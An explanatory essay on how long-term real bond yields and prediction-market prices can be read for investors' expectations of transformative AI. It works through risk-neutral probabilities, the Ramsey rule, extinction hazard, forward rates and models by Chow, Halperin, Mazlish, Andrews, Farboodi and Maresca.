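# What financial and prediction markets can reveal about expectations of transformative AI

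## How a price can carry a belief about the future

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the human condition at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of whether and when it will arrive come from surveys and from models of computing power. People who answer surveys lose nothing by being wrong, but investors and bettors lose money if they misjudge the future. Economists have therefore asked whether the prices at which people make thirty-year loans, buy shares and place bets show what they expect of AI.

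The term "transformative AI" is loose, so each study has to define it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, take the term from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky and split it into two cases. In the aligned case, AI pursues goals that match human values and world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it in under three years. In the unaligned case, AI causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, require only a large and sustained effect on living standards, mainly through consumption or existential risk. Investors could well expect such an effect without expecting growth of 30 per cent.

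An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving their own successors. Chow and colleagues trace the idea to a 1965 article by I. J. Good. An explosion might bring about transformative AI, but slower progress might too, so a price that bears on whether transformative AI will arrive may be useless for judging how it would arrive.

### A contract and a bond

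In a prediction market, traders can buy and sell a contract that pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date, such as an AI system passing a named test by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. Written rules, called resolution criteria, decide whether the event has happened. If the contract trades at 18 cents, a buyer risks 18 cents to gain 82. This price suggests that traders give the event an 18 per cent chance, but their actual estimate may differ.

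The terms of a 30-year inflation-linked government bond, known in the US as TIPS, do not mention AI. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government adjusts the principal (the sum it owes) in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal every six months. At the end it repays the adjusted principal or the original one, whichever is greater. The buyer therefore knows fairly well how many goods the bond will buy in thirty years, whatever happens to prices.

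A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it to its end date. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. To get the real rate from an ordinary bond's yield, an economist has to estimate expected inflation, and the estimate may be poor. An inflation-linked bond's payments adjust with prices, so its yield measures the real rate directly. In one week of July 2026, the ordinary 30-year bond yielded 5.06 per cent and the inflation-linked one 2.91 per cent (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). The two bonds would return the same if inflation averaged 2.15 per cent, the difference between their yields. At an auction that August, the inflation-linked bond sold at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, which Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) calls the highest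 in nearly 25 years.

Price and yield move in opposite directions because a bond's payments do not change once the government has issued it. Suppose a bond pays 100 dollars of today's purchasing power in thirty years and nothing before then. A buyer who pays 41.20 dollars for it earns 3 per cent a year. If other buyers bid the price up to 55.21 dollars, the next owner earns only 2 per cent a year, and if the price drops to 30.83 dollars, she earns 4 per cent. Richter gives a real example: an ordinary 30-year bond that the Treasury sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.406 per cent traded at about 48 cents on the dollar six years later, when comparable bonds yielded around 5 per cent. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. If the yield on the simple 30-year bond falls by ten basis points, its price rises by about 3 per cent, so small changes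 in yield can involve a good deal of money.

### What a dollar is worth when it arrives

One equation covers both instruments. The price of an asset today equals the expected product of its payoff and a quantity that economists call the stochastic discount factor:

V = E[M × Y]

Here V is the price, Y is what the asset pays at some future date, and E is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its likelihood. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. M is low in futures where people have grown rich, because extra consumption adds little to their lives, and high in futures where they have grown poor.

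The riskless bond pays one unit in every future, so Y drops out and the price is E[M]. If the bond makes its single payment after h years, its yield is E[M]^(−1/h) − 1, which gives the 3 per cent above when E[M] is 0.412 and h is 30. News about AI can change a company's future profits as well as M, so a jump in its share price could come from either. The riskless bond's price depends only on M, which is why Andrews and Farboodi work mainly with bonds.

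The contract pays one dollar only if the event happens. Let p be the true probability of the event, m1 the value of a dollar if it happens and m0 the value of a dollar if it does not. The equation then gives a price of p·m1. That figure includes a discount for waiting, which we can remove by dividing by the price of a riskless bond that pays on the same day. The bond pays in both cases and costs p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0. Ignoring interest, then, the price of the contract is:

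price = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0)

Suppose the event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and a dollar will be worth half as much to traders if it happens as if it doesn't, so m1 is 0.5 and m0 is 1. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the denominator is 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85, and the price is about 18 cents. The contract can trade at this price even if every trader believes the chance is 30 per cent and none has made a mistake. The price is below 30 cents because the buyer gives up her money whether or not the event happens, but collects the dollar only if it does, when a dollar is worth less to her.

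Economists call the 18 per cent a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability read straight off a price. It combines how likely an outcome is with how much money is worth if it happens. The halving in the example would follow if the event doubled traders' consumption and each doubling added the same amount to their satisfaction. Other assumptions give very different prices for the same 30 per cent chance.

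| Value of a dollar after the event, relative to a dollar without it | Price of the contract |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 46 cents |
| The same | 30 cents |
| Half | 18 cents |
| One tenth | 4 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

The top row describes a realistic case. Someone who expects AI to take her job would value a dollar more after the event, so she might buy the contract as insurance at a price above her own estimate of the odds. Someone who owns a large stake in AI companies would value a dollar less after the event, and might buy only at a price below their estimate. An outsider who sees a price of 18 cents, and knows only that a dollar will be worth between half and twice as much after the event, can conclude that the probability is between about 10 and 30 per cent.

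### When traders disagree

So far we have assumed that everyone holds the same belief. In real markets, people trade partly because they disagree, so it is less obvious whose belief the price represents.

*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derives conditions under which the price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens equals the average probability traders give that event. It assumes that each doubling of wealth adds equally to a trader's satisfaction, that rich and poor traders hold the same spread of beliefs, and that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet itself. At price π, a trader with wealth y who gives the event probability q buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts. She buys nothing if q equals π and sells if q is lower. Purchases and sales balance only when π equals the average q. If rich and poor traders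 hold different beliefs, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth.

Even without the assumption about satisfaction, the price stays close to the average belief as long as traders are averse to risk and their beliefs do not differ wildly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that when beliefs are spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is widest when the price is close to zero or one dollar, so prices are a less accurate guide to the average belief about events that most traders think unlikely.

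They were answering Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), whose argument had circulated since 2004. Manski considers traders who care only about their average winnings, so they stake everything they have whenever they disagree with the price. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer's money covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so the market balances only if there are two sellers for every buyer. We can infer that about two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33 per cent, but not how far below. The average belief could be as low as 11 per cent, if the sellers think the event impossible, or as high as 55, if the buyers think it certain.

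Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as an extreme case, and their test using the 2004 presidential election supports that view. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62 per cent of the public thought he was more likely to win. Under each set of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief consistent with both the price and the polls was close to 55 per cent.

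But transformative AI would change most traders' finances far more than an election does, which breaks the assumption that the event matters to traders only through the bet. The price may still be a decent estimate of average belief if the contract is on a test score that few people's incomes depend on. For an economic upheaval, the table above is the better guide, and using it requires an estimate of how much a dollar would be worth to traders if the upheaval happened.

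### Four beliefs a reader may want

People who consult prices about AI are often trying to forecast different things: the date a capability will arrive, faster economic growth, human extinction, or an intelligence explosion.

A contract is the natural instrument for the date of a capability. Its resolution criteria can name the test, and a series of contracts with successive deadlines gives a price for each interval. If "by 2030" trades at 18 cents and "by 2032" at 25, the price of the event falling between the two deadlines is 7 cents. Bond yields, by contrast, depend on capability only through its consequences. If a system matched every human skill and nobody found a profitable use for it, yields would probably move little. Andrews and Farboodi combine the two sorts of information by taking news about capability from Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, and examining how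 bond yields moved around the same dates.

Bonds are most useful for studying expectations of faster growth, because growth changes how much an extra dollar will matter to bondholders. Comparing bonds of different lengths also gives a rough idea of timing. Suppose a ten-year real bond yields 2 per cent and a thirty-year one yields 3, each with a single payment at the end. The longer bond must then earn about 3.5 per cent a year over its last twenty years, and an economist can ask what investors expect of those two decades in particular. A contract on growth is also possible, because statistical offices publish the figures that would settle it, but its price is affected by all the problems with m1 just described.

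The contract's price cannot reveal the probability of extinction. Nobody would be left to spend the dollar, so m1 is zero, and the price is zero whether the probability is 1 per cent or 90. The bond's price does respond to that probability. Futures in which everyone is dead contribute nothing to E[M], so a higher chance of extinction lowers the bond's price and raises its yield. On the standard theory that Chow and colleagues set out, faster growth also raises the yield, so the yield alone cannot show whether investors expect growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi add that an extra dollar would also be worth nothing in a world where everyone could consume without limit.

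Neither instrument measures expectations of an intelligence explosion well. A contract would need resolution criteria for a process that may take place inside a few companies, and someone would have to judge what counts as rapid and how much of the progress the AI systems had produced themselves. The bond yield depends on expected consumption and survival, whatever the cause. It might hardly move if investors expected slow manufacturing and regulation to hold back the benefits of an explosion, but it could move a lot if they expected ordinary progress to make everyone rich.

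### Whether the information is in the price at all

All of this assumes that traders have thought about AI and acted on their conclusions. The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably profit by trading on that information. If the hypothesis holds for AI, someone who follows public news about AI has no reason to expect their forecast to beat the one implied by bond prices.

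In the online post that grew into their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Yields also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Richter attributes the real 30-year yield of −0.6 per cent at the end of 2021 to the Federal Reserve, which had bought a large part of a rather small market. Economists disagree about whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In a model by Maresca, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the riskless rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have been debating the question too.

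Several kinds of evidence might settle the argument. Economic theory predicts which way yields should move, and decades of interest-rate data show whether they have moved that way with growth. Event studies test whether prices move unusually around news such as the release of a new AI model. Share prices and corporate investment provide evidence from the companies that are spending the money. Research on traders examines whether they act on their beliefs, and how much the limits to arbitrage (the costs, risks and constraints that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price) hold them back. Prediction markets have a track record, and experimenters have studied what happens to their prices when the outcome is years away. A few economists and forecasters have tried to design contracts for events that are hard to verify or that would leave nobody alive to collect the payout.

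## Why standard theory says transformative AI would raise interest rates

People save because they expect to want money later. If they expect to be very rich or dead soon, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to get a loan. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 online post. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), they still predict a large rise in long-term real rates whether AI makes people rich or kills them. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version makes the same prediction, with the qualification that if AI makes people less certain about their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

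The threshold for the aligned case, growth in world output of 30 per cent a year, comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who calls such growth explosive. It is roughly ten times the present rate, and Chow and colleagues treat it as approximate because nothing like it has ever happened. For the unaligned case they cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That wording is broader than the paper's own definition, which covers only extinction. The difference matters for interest rates because people who survived but lost power to AI might still want money.

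The argument depends on how much people will be consuming when a bond pays out, and on whether anyone will be alive then. It holds whether growth speeds up for years before AI arrives or only afterwards.

### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule connects the real interest rate to how fast people expect their consumption to grow. We can derive it from one person's decision about whether to lend one more unit of consumption for a year. She consumes C0 this year and C1 next year. Her marginal utility, u'(C), is the satisfaction she gets from one extra unit when she already consumes C, and it falls as C rises. Her rate of time preference, ρ (rho), is the rate at which she discounts satisfaction merely because it comes later.

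Lending the unit costs her u'(C0) today. A year later she receives 1 + r units, where r is the real interest rate. Each of them adds u'(C1) to her satisfaction, which she multiplies by e^(−ρ) because she has had to wait. If the gain is bigger than the cost she lends more, and if it is smaller she lends less. She is content with her saving only when the two are equal:

u'(C0) = e^(−ρ) × (1 + r) × u'(C1)

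Economists call this the Euler equation. To get a usable formula from it, we need to know how quickly marginal utility falls. The usual assumption is that u'(C) = C^(−γ), so that when consumption rises by 1 per cent, marginal utility falls by about γ (gamma) per cent. Putting this into the Euler equation and rearranging gives:

1 + r = e^ρ × (C1/C0)^γ

Now take logarithms of both sides. If g is the growth rate of consumption, and we compound both r and g continuously, the result is the Ramsey rule:

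r = ρ + γg

The paper uses 1/σ in place of the γ used here. Its σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. In the 2023 post, however, σ stands for γ itself. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, which means each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction.

The saver described so far takes the interest rate as given and adjusts her saving to it. A whole economy has less room to adjust, because every borrower needs a lender and future goods can't be consumed now. If everyone learns that they will be much richer in the 2040s, everyone will want to borrow against that future income. The interest rate therefore rises until people are willing to consume only what is available now. Chow and colleagues simplify this step by holding the path of consumption fixed.

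With time preference of 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and logarithmic utility, the rule gives a real rate of 3 per cent. If growth rises to 30 per cent, the rate becomes 31 per cent. Chow and colleagues note that real rates in their data had never gone above 5 per cent. But the size of the jump depends heavily on γ, and economists have not agreed on its value. The paper gives a usual range for σ of 0.2 to 2, which puts γ, its reciprocal, between 0.5 and 5.

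| γ | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |
| 5 | 11% | 151% |

The bottom row implies a real rate of 11 per cent in ordinary times, which is hard to believe. If the simple rule is roughly right, γ is probably nearer the values at the top of the table. Even with those values, explosive growth would push real rates far above anything in the data.

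### Adding a chance of extinction

Suppose that each year there is a chance λ (lambda) that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. This is a hazard rate. The lender will be around to spend her 1 + r units only with probability e^(−λ), so the gain side of the Euler equation shrinks by that factor. The cost side does not change, because she is certainly alive today. Working through the same steps gives:

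r = ρ + λ + γg

A hazard of 1 per cent a year thus adds one percentage point to the real rate. Chow and colleagues include it in ρ because it has the same effect as greater impatience. With growth at 2 per cent and γ at 1, a hazard of 28 per cent a year would produce the same 31 per cent rate as explosive growth with no danger. Expected growth and the risk of death enter the formula through different terms, but both raise the interest rate by making a unit of future consumption less useful than a unit now.

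This applies to extinction but not to lesser catastrophes. A war or a crash that leaves survivors poor makes an extra unit of consumption more valuable to them, so people who fear one have reason to save more, and safe interest rates fall. Economists have studied such disasters for decades because shares collapse while a sound government keeps paying its debts, whereas in an extinction shares and bonds would both return −100 per cent.

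Andrews and Farboodi derive a test from this. If two assets pay out on the same date and at no other time, a 10 per cent chance that everyone is dead by then cuts the price of each by 10 per cent and leaves the ratio of the prices unchanged. A 10 per cent chance that the world is by then so rich that nobody needs money has the same effect. So if news about AI changes the ratio, something other than these two probabilities must have changed.

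### When growth is uncertain

The Ramsey rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. If they don't, the rate depends on the average of marginal utility over all the futures they think possible, and poor futures count for more in that average than rich ones. When growth follows a bell curve with variance Var, Chow and colleagues give the rate as:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

The last term is the effect of precautionary saving, which means AI could raise average growth and still lower the interest rate. Suppose people think output next year has a 30 per cent chance of growing by 30 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of shrinking by 9 per cent. Average growth is then 2.7 per cent, above the usual 2 per cent. But with logarithmic utility, the real rate drops from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because people save mainly to guard against a fall in output.

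Chow and colleagues show that standard theory predicts higher rates after any news that people will be richer in at least one possible future and poorer in none, such as news that AI will either enrich everyone or do nothing. If the news is instead that AI will either enrich everyone or ruin the economy without killing anyone, the effect on rates depends on the odds and on how bad the ruin would be.

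### Savers without insurance, and savers who grow old

The derivation also treats the economy as one immortal household. Real people lose jobs and fall ill, and they often cannot insure themselves against it or borrow to get through it. Economists call this situation incomplete markets. In a benchmark case that Chow and colleagues take from Iván Werning, where these personal misfortunes have no connection with how the whole economy is doing, the rule becomes:

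r = ρ + γg − k

Here k reflects the worries of the person who most wants to save, since that person's saving holds the rate down. If k is 2 percentage points, the ordinary real rate is 1 per cent instead of 3, and the rate under explosive growth is 29 per cent instead of 31, so AI still raises the rate by 28 percentage points.

If personal misfortunes do rise and fall with the economy, the size of the effect also depends on how closely the keenest saver's income follows everyone else's. Higher future consumption still raises the rate if nothing else changes, but a technology that might take people's jobs could change much else. In their post, Chow and colleagues accepted that unequal gains would dampen the rise in rates, but thought critics exaggerated this. They argued that the wealthiest investors have the most influence on bond prices and would want to spend some of their future wealth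 early, and that growth of 30 per cent across a whole economy could hardly fail to benefit most people.

Other models give conflicting predictions about how an unequal transition would affect interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that rates rise substantially in the years before. In his later model, which uses a different mechanism, rates fall.

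Overlapping-generations models do not assume an immortal household. In the simple version that Chow and colleagues use, each person lives for two periods and has logarithmic utility, and new people are born as the old die. The real rate then equals ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. An extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by one percentage point, as in the original rule with γ = 1. This result supports the rule less than it appears to, because such models can have several equilibria without further assumptions, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge.

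All of these versions describe long-term rates. Over a year or two, prices and wages are slow to adjust, so a central bank can slow the economy by raising interest rates, and high rates go with low growth. Over decades, prices and wages catch up, and growth drives interest rates. Someone looking for beliefs about AI should therefore look at thirty-year bonds and ignore the rate the central bank sets from month to month.

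The versions also assume that growth makes an extra unit of consumption less valuable. Chow and colleagues describe two cases where it would not. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves them valuing extra consumption as much as before. The same happens if new goods keep appearing that are worth having at any level of wealth. In either case, expectations of growth would not change interest rates, though fear of extinction would still raise them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing".

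### A thirty-year yield, worked through

Take a real bond that makes a single payment in thirty years, and keep time preference at 1 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and utility logarithmic. If AI never comes, a unit of consumption at the end is worth e^(−0.03×30) = 0.407 units today, so a bond that pays 100 dollars costs 40.70. (The 3 per cent bond in the previous section cost slightly more because its interest compounded yearly.)

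Now let transformative AI arrive within the thirty years with probability p, and suppose that money is worthless afterwards, because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they could want. The bond is then worth something only in the futures without AI:

price = (1 − p) × e^(−0.9)

To turn a price into a yield, take its logarithm, reverse the sign and divide by the number of years:

yield = 3% − ln(1 − p)/30

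The second term is λ, the average yearly hazard that gives a total probability of p over thirty years.

| Chance of AI within 30 years | Price of a bond paying 100 dollars | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.70 | 3.00% |
| 5% | 38.60 | 3.17% |
| 10% | 36.60 | 3.35% |
| 25% | 30.50 | 3.96% |
| 50% | 20.30 | 5.31% |
| 80% | 8.10 | 8.36% |
| 95% | 2.00 | 12.99% |

In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. Part of the explanation could be that even an extraordinary belief can have a small effect on yields. A 10 per cent chance that money becomes worthless within thirty years adds only 35 basis points to the 30-year yield. The real yield on 30-year US bonds rose by about ten times as much between the end of 2021 and August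 2026, and much of that rise probably had nothing to do with AI.

Inferring p is harder still because we never know exactly what the yield would be without AI. If an economist can place that yield only between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent, and the actual yield is 3.35 per cent, she can conclude only that p is between zero and a little over 22 per cent, a range too wide to distinguish people who dismiss transformative AI from people who have changed careers because of it.

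Each increase in probability raises yields more when the probability is already high. Going from 10 to 20 per cent adds 39 basis points, while going from 80 to 90 per cent adds 231. Bond yields are therefore much better for ruling out that investors are nearly certain of AI than for detecting that they give it a modest chance. A given probability of AI arriving before a bond matures raises yields more on shorter bonds, because that probability is spread over fewer years. On a ten-year bond, a 10 per cent chance of arrival within the decade adds 105 basis points and a 50 per cent chance adds 693.

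Assuming that money becomes worthless makes little difference to the yield if AI arrives early enough. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives in year 20 and brings growth of 30 per cent a year from then on, a dollar in year 30 is worth about 6 per cent of what it would have been worth without AI. The yield is then 5.1 per cent, close to the 5.3 in the table. If AI arrives in year 28 instead, the bond pays out after only two years of rapid growth and the yield is 3.8 per cent, so a thirty-year bond is a poor guide to a boom that begins just before it matures.

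### Dating the arrival

To date the arrival of AI from bonds of different lengths, an economist would use the forward rate, which is the interest rate that investors can fix today for a loan starting at a later date. If P(s) and P(t) are the prices of bonds that make one payment in year s and in year t, the forward rate between the two dates is:

forward rate = ln(P(s)/P(t)) / (t − s)

In the worked example, this equals 3 per cent plus the average hazard between year s and year t. Hazards from earlier years cancel out because they reduce both prices in the same proportion. Suppose investors think there is a 40 per cent chance that AI arrives in the second decade from now, and no chance in the first or the third.

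| Decade | Yield on a bond ending with the decade | Forward rate for the decade |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| Second | 5.55% | 8.11% |
| Third | 4.70% | 3.00% |

An economist who saw only the thirty-year yield could tell that something unusual was priced in, but not when it might happen. The forward rates place it in the second decade. They return to 3 per cent in the third decade because bonds that long get all their value from futures in which AI has not arrived. The forward rate would eventually fall similarly if AI brought lasting growth of 30 per cent instead of making money worthless, since a dollar in those futures would soon be worth almost nothing.

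Forward rates calculated from actual bonds are noisier because they magnify small errors in yields. If some distortion raises the thirty-year yield by 10 basis points and leaves the twenty-year yield unchanged, the forward rate for the third decade rises by 30 basis points. Yields on inflation-linked bonds contain such distortions because buyers want compensation for uncertainty about future real rates and for holding bonds that are harder to sell than ordinary ones. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are fairly small, but the effect of a modest chance of transformative AI on yields would also be small.

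A rise in forward rates would also not show what kind of AI the investors had in mind. Andrews and Farboodi use changes in forward yields to separate the effect of uncertainty from all other effects, but this does not separate the effect of growth from that of extreme outcomes such as extinction.

### Do people who fear doom spend their savings?

Some critics accept that expecting AI to make people richer would raise interest rates, but reject the claim that expecting extinction would do the same. They doubt that people who expect the world to end actually borrow money to spend, and they think doing so would be a bad strategy. They argue that people who fear extinction should plan for the futures in which humanity survives, because their choices make a difference only in those futures, and they will have to repay their debts in them.

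The card-game analogy leaves out the enjoyment people get from their lives along the way. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of extinction within thirty years can count on enjoying a holiday this summer, but has only an even chance of enjoying one she puts off for thirty years. The Euler equation includes the futures in which she survives and regrets having spent the money, and it still implies that she saves less than she would without the risk. Interest rates rise even if she doesn't borrow, as long as ordinary savers put aside a little less each month.

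Chow and colleagues cite evidence that people behave like this, from studies of people who came to expect longer or shorter lives or who differed in how long they expected to live. When a new AIDS therapy reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer because of it saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, researchers gave better information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In US survey data, people who are pessimistic about their survival save less, even after allowing for attitudes to risk and social and economic circumstances.

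These findings fit the theory, but none of them concerns human extinction. The effect of extinction risk could be larger than the studies suggest, because a dying parent may still save for her children, and extinction would remove that motive. It could also be smaller, because a diagnosis is more vivid than a probability that AI researchers argue about. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that lower saving by individuals need not raise interest rates across a whole economy. Their closest evidence on a whole population comes from Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3 per cent.

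Fear of nuclear war should be the best comparison, but the post and the paper disagree about how it relates to saving. According to the post, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict during the Cold War saved less. The November 2023 draft of the paper reports that greater fear went with higher saving in the US, and with lower saving only in a comparison of 19 rich countries. Until this conflict is resolved, the evidence supports neither side. The comparison is also imperfect because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people might sensibly save in case they were among them.

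Chow and colleagues also reply that households need not think about extinction. If professional investors foresee the danger, they can price it into bonds while everyone else saves as usual.

### A chance of stagnation

Another objection is that investors may give some weight to transformative AI and some to decades of stagnation, and the two could offset each other and leave the yield looking normal. In their post, Chow and colleagues addressed this kind of uncertainty by noting that the interest rate reflects an average over possible futures, with more weight on those where money is worth more. The theory can therefore account for stagnation, but the weighting makes the problem worse. Money is worth more in a stagnant economy than in a growing one, so stagnant futures count for more in the average.

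In the worked example, a unit of consumption after thirty years with no growth is worth 0.741 units today, against 0.407 with the usual 2 per cent growth. A 10 per cent chance of AI raises the yield from 3 to 3.35 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of such stagnation lowers it to 3.20 per cent, and a 12 per cent chance would bring it all the way back to 3 per cent.

Chow and colleagues also argue that the increase in growth they envisage would outweigh other influences on interest rates. This holds only if investors think transformative AI is likely. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, the yield stays above 3.3 per cent even if growth stagnates in every future without AI, but if they put it at 10 per cent, a fairly ordinary worry about slow growth can completely offset AI's effect on the yield.

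## Models in which transformative AI leaves interest rates low

The Ramsey rule predicts high interest rates under transformative AI because it assumes that growth makes everyone richer, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. Several economists have changed some of these assumptions and found that AI could speed up growth while safe interest rates stay flat or fall. If they are right, we can infer much less from low long-term rates about what investors expect of AI.

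### Saving in case things go wrong

Precautionary saving is the last term in the Ramsey rule for uncertain growth:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²Var

AI lowers the interest rate if it increases the last term by more than it increases γg. This requires the variance of growth to rise by more than 2/γ times the rise in average growth. Suppose γ is 1 and people who were certain of 2 per cent growth now expect 11 per cent on average. The variance would have to exceed 0.18, which is a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points. Output would then shrink in about four years out of ten, which nobody expects of a whole economy.

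For long bonds, less uncertainty is needed to cancel the effect of faster growth if investors do not know which growth rate the economy will settle at, because a mistake about the rate compounds every year. For a thirty-year bond, the last term is then thirty times as large. A standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points in that growth rate is enough when γ is 1, and 5.5 points is enough when γ is 2.

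This effect comes almost entirely from possible disasters. At the point where the two terms cancel, half the bond's value comes from futures in which consumption shrinks by more than 7 per cent a year for thirty years, leaving people with less than an eighth of what they have now. With γ at 1, investors give those futures only about a 1 per cent chance. If they believed that consumption could not end up below today's level, the same uncertainty would leave the yield at 6.7 per cent instead of 3. Uncertainty about how much AI will improve their lives is therefore not enough to keep the yield at 3 per cent. Investors must also fear that AI will leave them alive but much poorer.

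Greater fear can lower interest rates even if the risks stay the same. In a two-period example in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026), households save before they know how productive the economy will be. Households that are more sensitive to risk give more weight to futures where they would need the money most, so they save more. Their savings become capital for the next period's production, and the larger supply of capital lowers the interest rate. By the same logic, alarming news coverage of AI could push yields down without changing anyone's estimate of the risks.

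Andrews and Farboodi estimate that changes in uncertainty explain very little of the fall in bond yields around AI model releases. But their calculation treats all investors as one person who receives the economy's average consumption, so it leaves out investors, such as some office workers, who expect the economy to boom but don't expect to share in the gains.

### Who gains from AI and who buys bonds

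Caleb Maresca's two models, which predict opposite movements in safe rates, differ over who gains from AI. In Maresca's 2025 model, transformative AI permanently raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year and replaces all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives, compared with the average household:

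share of AI labour = (own capital / average capital)^a

The exponent a measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If a is 0, every household gets an equal share, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without the risk of extinction. If a is 1, a household with 10 per cent more capital than average gets 10 per cent more AI labour.

Owning capital therefore brings its ordinary return plus a larger claim on AI labour. Bonds bring only interest, because in this model they do not count towards the share. People will lend only if the interest rate makes up for the claim they forgo, so the interest rate rises above the return on capital. The gap grows with *a* and with the chance that AI arrives in the coming year.

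Maresca takes that chance from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, which puts more weight on an early arrival. With logarithmic utility, the model gives these rates in its first year:

| Exponent a | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
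| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Growth alone barely changes the one-year rate, because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. Competition for AI labour raises the rate to between 10 and 16 per cent. The households are identical and all save more, so none gains an advantage from competing.

Households in the model also save about 80 per cent of output at the start, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The assumption that bonds give no advantage in the contest for AI labour is a more serious problem for anyone using the model to interpret bond yields. If a household could sell its bonds on the day AI arrived and get the same share of AI labour as an owner of capital, lenders would no longer need compensation for holding bonds instead of capital. The interest rate would then follow the return on capital,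 which falls in the model as everyone saves.

Maresca's 2026 paper, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, drops the assumption that households are identical. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds miss those gains, and their labour may lose value too. Their consumption can therefore fall even as total consumption rises sharply, so they want to save.

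According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, the riskless rate in this model falls to near zero while the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe asset, rises from 6 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly. Investors could therefore be sure that AI would transform the economy even if the thirty-year yield barely moved.

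| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Identical | Differ in their exposure to risky assets |
| Growth after AI arrives | 30% | 11% |
| Who gains | All households equally, though each tries to get ahead | Mainly investors in risky assets |
| Safe interest rate | 10–16% on one-year loans before AI arrives | Near zero |
| Return on risky capital | Below the safe rate | More than 20 points above the safe rate |

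Unequal gains alone do not make transformative AI lower interest rates rather than raise them. Investors might expect their consumption to grow by 15 per cent a year while workers expect theirs to shrink by 1 per cent. With time preference of 1 per cent and γ of 1, the Ramsey rule implies that workers would lend at any rate above zero and investors would borrow at any rate up to 16 per cent. If they could trade freely, investors would borrow heavily and bid the rate up. The rate would stay near zero only if investors could not borrow against their expected gains or did not want to.

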